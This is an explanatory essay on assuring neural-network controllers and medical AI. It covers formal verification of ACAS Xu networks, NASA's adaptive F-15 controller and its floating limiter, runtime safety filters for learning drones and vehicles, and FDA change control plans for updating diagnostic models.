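In the temperature model, suppose the true value is 1, the first sensor is correct and the second may read anything from 0 to 1. The alarm sounds above 0.5, so the property to verify is that the output stays above 0.5. At checkpoint A, the output is 0.9 + 0.1x₂, which is never less than 0.9, so the property holds for every possible reading. At checkpoint B, the output is 0.1 + 0.9x₂, and x₂ = 0 is a counterexample because the output is then 0.1. The engineers learn which checkpoint is safe in this situation without interpreting attributions.

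ReLUs make proofs harder. Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

and suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5 for x between 0 and 2. A quick method bounds each part separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference is at most 2. This is too high to prove the property, because the calculation ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

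A verifier can split the range at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches on. Below 1, f equals x, which is at most 1. Above 1, f equals x − (x − 1), which is always 1, so the property holds. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so practical tools try to rule out large groups of them at once.

The best-known example is ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots or drones how to avoid a collision. Its advice comes from precalculated tables, which are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. Werner and colleagues describe attempts to compress the tables with neural networks. The networks take much less memory but do not reproduce the tables perfectly, so some researchers have proposed a hybrid design that preserves the correct advice.

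In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a verifier called Reluplex on 45 such networks for ACAS Xu, the version for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs, each of which can be active or inactive, giving up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The inputs were the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The outputs were scores for five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

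Reluplex proved that the 42 networks it checked would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and approaching, within the specified range of angles and speeds. It found a counterexample to a property limiting how the advice could change after a weak left turn, and it timed out on another property.

Each proof concerned one piece of advice at one moment. It did not show that a sequence of advice would keep two aircraft apart, that the sensors would measure the distance correctly, or that the required advice was right. Reluplex also analysed the network's mathematics, but an onboard computer rounds its results. A proof that holds by a tiny margin may fail after rounding, so the final step of learning assurance still matters.

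Verification tools have since become much faster. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition, tools score by proving that a network has a given property, or finding a counterexample, within a time limit. The tool α,β-CROWN had the highest total score each year from 2021 to 2025. Competition problems have included the ACAS Xu networks, small transformers, and image classifiers with millions of parameters.

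However, the properties for image networks are much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. Although engineers can define "an aircraft ahead and approaching" with a few ranges of distance, angle and speed, nobody can write an equivalent formula for every image that contains a runway. A typical competition problem is therefore to determine whether the network's answer for one image could change if every pixel became slightly brighter or darker, often by only one or two levels out of 255. Fog or low sun would change the pixels far more, and a proof for one image does not cover the next.

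Retraining invalidates a proof as well as a test count, because the proof applies to particular weights. A team can still check every candidate version against the same written property automatically. Since a proof covers the whole stated range, a version cannot pass by luck, as it can with a finite set of tests. But someone has to think of the property first, as someone had to suspect the hospital tag before testing an X-ray network for it.

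## Systems that change in use: an F-15 flight controller and updatable medical devices

EASA's ban on learning in service lets engineers test the exact network that will fly. But some networks are useful only if they can change. A damaged aircraft may respond to the controls in ways nobody trained for, and a diagnostic tool may need retraining when a hospital's patients or scanners change. NASA let a neural network learn in flight on a modified F-15, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers agree on updates with it in advance.

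### A network that learned in flight

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes NASA's 2006 flights with its Intelligent Flight Control System. The aircraft was an early F-15 with added canards, small movable wings in front of the main ones. NASA wanted the system to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft.

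The pilot's stick movements first went to a reference model, which calculated how an aircraft with good handling would respond. A conventional controller then used simplified aerodynamics to work out how to move the control surfaces to get that response, and corrected the remaining errors. The neural network added a further correction when those errors became unusually large.

It was a tiny network, with 7 weights for pitch (nose up or down), 6 for roll and 10 for yaw (nose left or right). Each weight multiplied one signal, such as the roll command, so the network was learning how much of each signal to add to the controls. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the learning rule. For a single weight w it is

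Δw = −G ( e·b + L·|e|·w ) Δt

Here e is the error signal, b is the input that the weight multiplies, G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weight back towards zero. The time step Δt is 0.0125 seconds, so the weights could change 80 times a second. Suppose w = 1, b = 0.5, e = −0.4, G = 2 and L = 0.1. The term in brackets is −0.2 + 0.04 = −0.16, and the weight rises by 0.004 in one step. The network did not need correct answers or information about which part of the aircraft had failed.

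The engineers gave the network a "dead zone", a range of errors that it ignored, so that it would not keep adjusting to small, ordinary ones. They set this range at 120% of the errors they had seen in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft.

### Flights with simulated failures

NASA simulated the failures in software. One program froze the left stabilator, half of the movable horizontal tail, which controls pitch and roll. Pulling the stick then produced half the expected pitching force and rolled the aircraft. Another program made the aircraft less stable by applying a multiplier to the canards' response to the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. A multiplier of 1 left the response normal, and negative values reversed it.

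The network helped most with the canard failure. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured the phase margin, which is how much extra lag the control loop could tolerate before it became unstable:

| Canard multiplier | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 41° | 47° |
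| −1.25 | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 17° | 46° |

Bosworth calculated the margins with learning by fixing the weights at their average values over the test manoeuvre, a choice the paper calls somewhat arbitrary. The figures therefore describe a fixed version of a controller that was still changing.

The weights did not reliably settle, especially after the larger failures. When the pilot repeated a manoeuvre at a multiplier of −1.5, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its stability margin at high frequencies shrank. Bosworth warns that continued adaptation could eventually have set off structural vibrations. The network responded only to tracking errors, so it would not have reacted to the shrinking margin until the aircraft began to oscillate.

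Results with the frozen stabilator were mixed. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). These are their ratings for holding a precise position:

| Position of frozen stabilator | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
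| Normal setting | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2° from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4° from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between flights without the network's help, because the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. This left the network less room to show an improvement. Pilot B's ratings of 7 reflect a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are mistimed relative to the aircraft's response and keep the aircraft rocking.

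### Finding the weight behind the oscillation

To investigate the oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes fixed the weights in a mathematical model of the aircraft at the values recorded at the end of the task, then changed them one at a time. The main cause was a pitch weight of 0.33 that multiplied the roll command. Setting it to zero restored the normal roll response, but the aircraft then pitched more whenever the pilot tried to roll.

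Changing a roll weight from −0.15 to −0.5 also corrected the roll response, with no apparent drawback. The network had not made this change itself because the roll errors during the oscillation all fell inside the dead zone.

This is a much stronger explanation than a heat map, because the engineers could predict what would happen if they changed the cause. They had only 23 weights, each with a known physical role, and a model of the aircraft that they had checked against flight data. Even so, they were explaining a saved copy of the weights after the pilot had experienced the problem.

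Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found a more general fault in the design. One of the network's inputs, b, was closely related to the error signal, e. If b is roughly proportional to e, their product is roughly proportional to e², which is never negative. The weight therefore tends to grow in one direction, whether the error is positive or negative. Delays of four or five time steps between the computers made this worse by producing errors the network could not remove.

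They replaced that input, made the dead zones smaller and simpler, slowed learning during large manoeuvres and made the weights decay over time. With the stabilator frozen at its normal setting, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without learning, 5 with the original network and 3 with the new one. In a separate rolling manoeuvre, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without learning to 7 with the new network. The improvement in ratings is based on very few flights, and Burken and colleagues say they would need more data for a definitive rating.

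Bomben and colleagues see a deeper problem in the extensive simulator tuning that the original system needed, which "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The flights showed that a network could adapt to failures its designers had prepared for, but they are weaker evidence that it could adapt to damage nobody expected.

### Limiting the damage the network could do

The engineers had a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. Such a proof shows that a quantity similar to energy cannot grow without limit. But an aircraft can rock back and forth while its tracking error stays within the bound, so the proof did not rule out the oscillations that Pilot B experienced. The engineers also put fixed limits on the size of the weights.

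They still had to assume that the network might fail completely, especially as it ran on a single computer with no duplicate. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues treat the worst case as a "hardover", in which the network suddenly drives a control surface as far as it will go. Their first defence switched back to the conventional controller when the aircraft exceeded limits on speed, angle, acceleration and other measurements.

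In a simulated hardover, this defence disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", which let the network's command move freely inside a narrow window that could drift slowly to follow it. The network could still make small, quick corrections or large, gradual ones, but not large, sudden ones. The limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

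If the command reached the edge of the window, the limiter slowed it and stopped the network from learning. If the command stayed there for 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional controller took over. Larson and colleagues tested the limiter by inserting a hardover at every half-second of simulated manoeuvres, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In actual flight, the limiter disengaged the network a few times during aggressive manoeuvres.

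Engineers on the ground also watched the weights on charts and tables during each flight, which helped them follow what the network was doing. The main defence, the floating limiter, did not depend on their understanding the network, because it worked on the commands regardless of what the network had learned.

### How runtime assurance works

The simulated hardover shows why a safeguard has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor, a simple backup controller and a safe set, which contains all the states from which the backup can still prevent harm. At each step:

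1. The learning controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the system, allowing for disturbances such as wind.
3. If every predicted state is inside the safe set, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

If the system starts inside the safe set and the backup can always keep it there, the system will stay there whatever the learning controller proposes. This holds after every weight update because it doesn't depend on how the learning controller chooses its actions.

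Suppose a small vehicle is travelling towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². From a speed of v, it needs a distance of v²/(2 × 5) to stop, so a state is safe if the wall is at least that far away. A network chooses an acceleration every half-second, and twice in a row it proposes speeding up at 2 m/s²:

| | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Current speed | 10 m/s | 11 m/s |
| Current distance to wall | 20 m | 14.75 m |
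| Predicted speed | 11 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Predicted distance to wall | 14.75 m | 9 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 12.1 m | 14.4 m |
| Monitor's decision | Allow | Reject |

The second proposal would make a collision with the wall unavoidable, although the impact would not come within the next half-second. The monitor rejects it, and the backup brakes from 11 m/s and stops 2.65 m from the wall.

The vehicle does not need full braking at this moment. A safety filter can instead make the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the vehicle safe. Here, braking at 2.5 m/s² for the next half-second would leave the vehicle 9.56 m from the wall, with 9.51 m needed to stop. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes such a filter on an F-16. The filter adjusted a human pilot's commands to enforce limits on acceleration, altitude and location. The same mechanism could supervise an AI pilot,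 but these flights did not test it with a network still learning.

For most machines, no simple formula describes the safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that simulates the proposed action followed by a series of backup actions, and reports no safety violations in tests of it. Calculating the full safe set becomes impractical beyond six continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds. A neural network can estimate the set for larger systems, but the filter then loses its formal guarantee.

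### A drone that learned behind a filter

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) trained a neural controller while a small drone flew through a narrowing artificial canyon. Air from the rotors bounced off the walls and pushed the drone around. Before each action, a monitor calculated the range of places the drone might reach and checked whether it would avoid the walls and be able to return to its current state. If not, a conventional controller acted instead and the network skipped that training step.

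A filter that assumes the worst possible disturbance can leave the network with little control. With fixed worst-case assumptions, the monitor classified an average of 25% of the network's actions as safe across the canyon. When the monitor estimated disturbances from recent flight data instead, the average rose to 63%. The researchers made five flights with each version.

The network's loss was the difference between its actions and the backup controller's, so it was learning to copy the backup. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can leave a network more freedom while it learns, but it does not show that the network learned to fly better than the backup.

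The less restrictive filter also gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only while disturbances stay within three standard deviations of the predicted average. If disturbances were independent and normally distributed, about 0.27% would fall outside that range. At the drone's rate of 50 steps a second, one would occur in any one direction about every seven seconds. Most would be harmless, but the filter can no longer rule out a collision. Hadjiloizou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover a sudden push from a person.

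A filter can also interfere with learning. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) combines a filter with an adaptive controller for a small aeroplane. When the filter changes a command, the aircraft no longer follows the controller's expected path. If the controller treats this difference as its own error, it issues stronger commands to counter the filter, and its parameters grow until they reach their limits. Adjusting the expected path whenever the filter intervenes corrects this. NASA's floating limiter avoided a similar problem by signalling the network to stop learning.

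### When the filter is wrong

A filter can fail if its model of the physics is wrong. In the braking example, suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s². After the monitor allows the first proposal, the vehicle is travelling at 11 m/s, 14.75 m from the wall, but it needs 15.1 m to stop. It hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s, although the monitor followed its rule correctly. Hadjiloizou and colleagues likewise needed to know the drone's basic dynamics in advance, and they simplified them for the calculation.

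Faulty sensors cause the same kind of error. If the vehicle's distance sensor reads 3 m too high, the wall is only 11.75 m away when the monitor receives a reading of 14.75 m, but the vehicle needs 12.1 m to stop. The drone in the canyon avoided most of this uncertainty because a motion-capture system in the laboratory measured its position, but an aircraft outdoors would not have such a system.

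*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested filters on networks that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is poor. Using a worst-case estimate of the drones' positions to override the networks' actions did not measurably improve safety. Giving the networks the same estimate and letting them choose the action reduced near collisions by 90%. The paper attributes the difference to the filter that overrode actions, which looked only one step ahead and so disrupted the longer manoeuvres the networks had learned.

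This result favours correcting the inputs, but doing so makes safety depend on the network again. Engineers would need evidence that the network responds well to the corrected inputs, and retraining could invalidate that evidence.

Runtime assurance also needs a backup that works. An aeroplane in the air cannot stop the way a car usually can. NASA could hand control back to its conventional system because pilots could still fly the aircraft with the simulated failures. With worse damage, the conventional controller might be the one unable to control the aircraft.

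### Agreeing medical updates in advance

A diagnostic tool has no fallback action equivalent to braking, and people usually cannot check a diagnosis within half a second of the tool producing it. The FDA therefore regulates changes to the model instead of individual outputs. A maker can describe future modifications in a predetermined change control plan, which it includes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again for each one.

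In 2019, the FDA proposed a framework for changes to AI-based medical software. It issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission.

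The white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan. The description of modifications states what may change. The modification protocol specifies how the maker will develop and test each update and what results the update must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

Suppose a company had such a plan for a model that predicts when patients can come off a ventilator. The plan might allow retraining each year on new patients, using the same 25 measurements. It might require each version to recognise at least 90% of patients who are ready and to label no more than 5% of the others as ready. If a new version recognises 92% but mislabels 7% of the others, the company has to keep the old version in use, even though the new one finds more of the patients who are ready. The plan would not cover extending the model to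 children.

### Retraining a test for lung disease

One company has already used a plan of this kind to retrain an authorised device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA had authorised the plan along with the original device. The device is "locked", meaning its parameters do not change while doctors use it.

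The retrained version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share without the disease that it clears). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the sets used for training, tuning and testing. Before releasing the update, they also had to show that it was not inferior to the previous version for particular groups of patients.

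The original targets prevent overall performance from declining gradually over successive updates. The comparison between groups gives less protection if each version only has to match the previous one. A non-inferiority test usually tolerates a small loss, and these losses could add up for one group while gains for other patients kept overall performance on target. A fixed performance minimum for each group would prevent this.

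*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found plans for only 28 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. The final guidance came out only in December 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of its effect. They also count plans rather than completed updates, and a company may never make the updates it has permission to make.

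Outsiders may find it hard to check how an update affects different patients. Of the 168 public device summaries, 73 included data on patients' sex and only 26 on race or ethnicity.

### Bounding actions and approving versions

NASA's limiter and the FDA's plans suit different kinds of change. The weights in the F-15's controller could change 80 times a second, so nobody could have tested each new version before it took effect. But the engineers could calculate how suddenly a command could change before it endangered the aircraft. A retrained diagnostic model changes rarely enough for its maker to test every version, but no simple limit on its output separates a correct diagnosis from a wrong one.

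The two approaches also let different faults through. The floating limiter protected the aircraft from violent commands but did not stop the network from contributing to Pilot B's oscillation. An updated diagnostic model can meet all its targets and still misdiagnose a patient whom the old version would have diagnosed correctly.

Neither approach requires anyone to explain what changed inside the model. The limiter checks commands, and a change control plan relies on test results. An update can therefore pass even if it reaches the same accuracy by using different features. Checkpoint B of the temperature model, for example, would pass under a plan that tested only working sensors. A runtime monitor that relied on the second sensor would not help if that sensor failed. The maker would have to include failed sensors in the plan's tests or give the monitor an independent thermometer to catch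 the fault.
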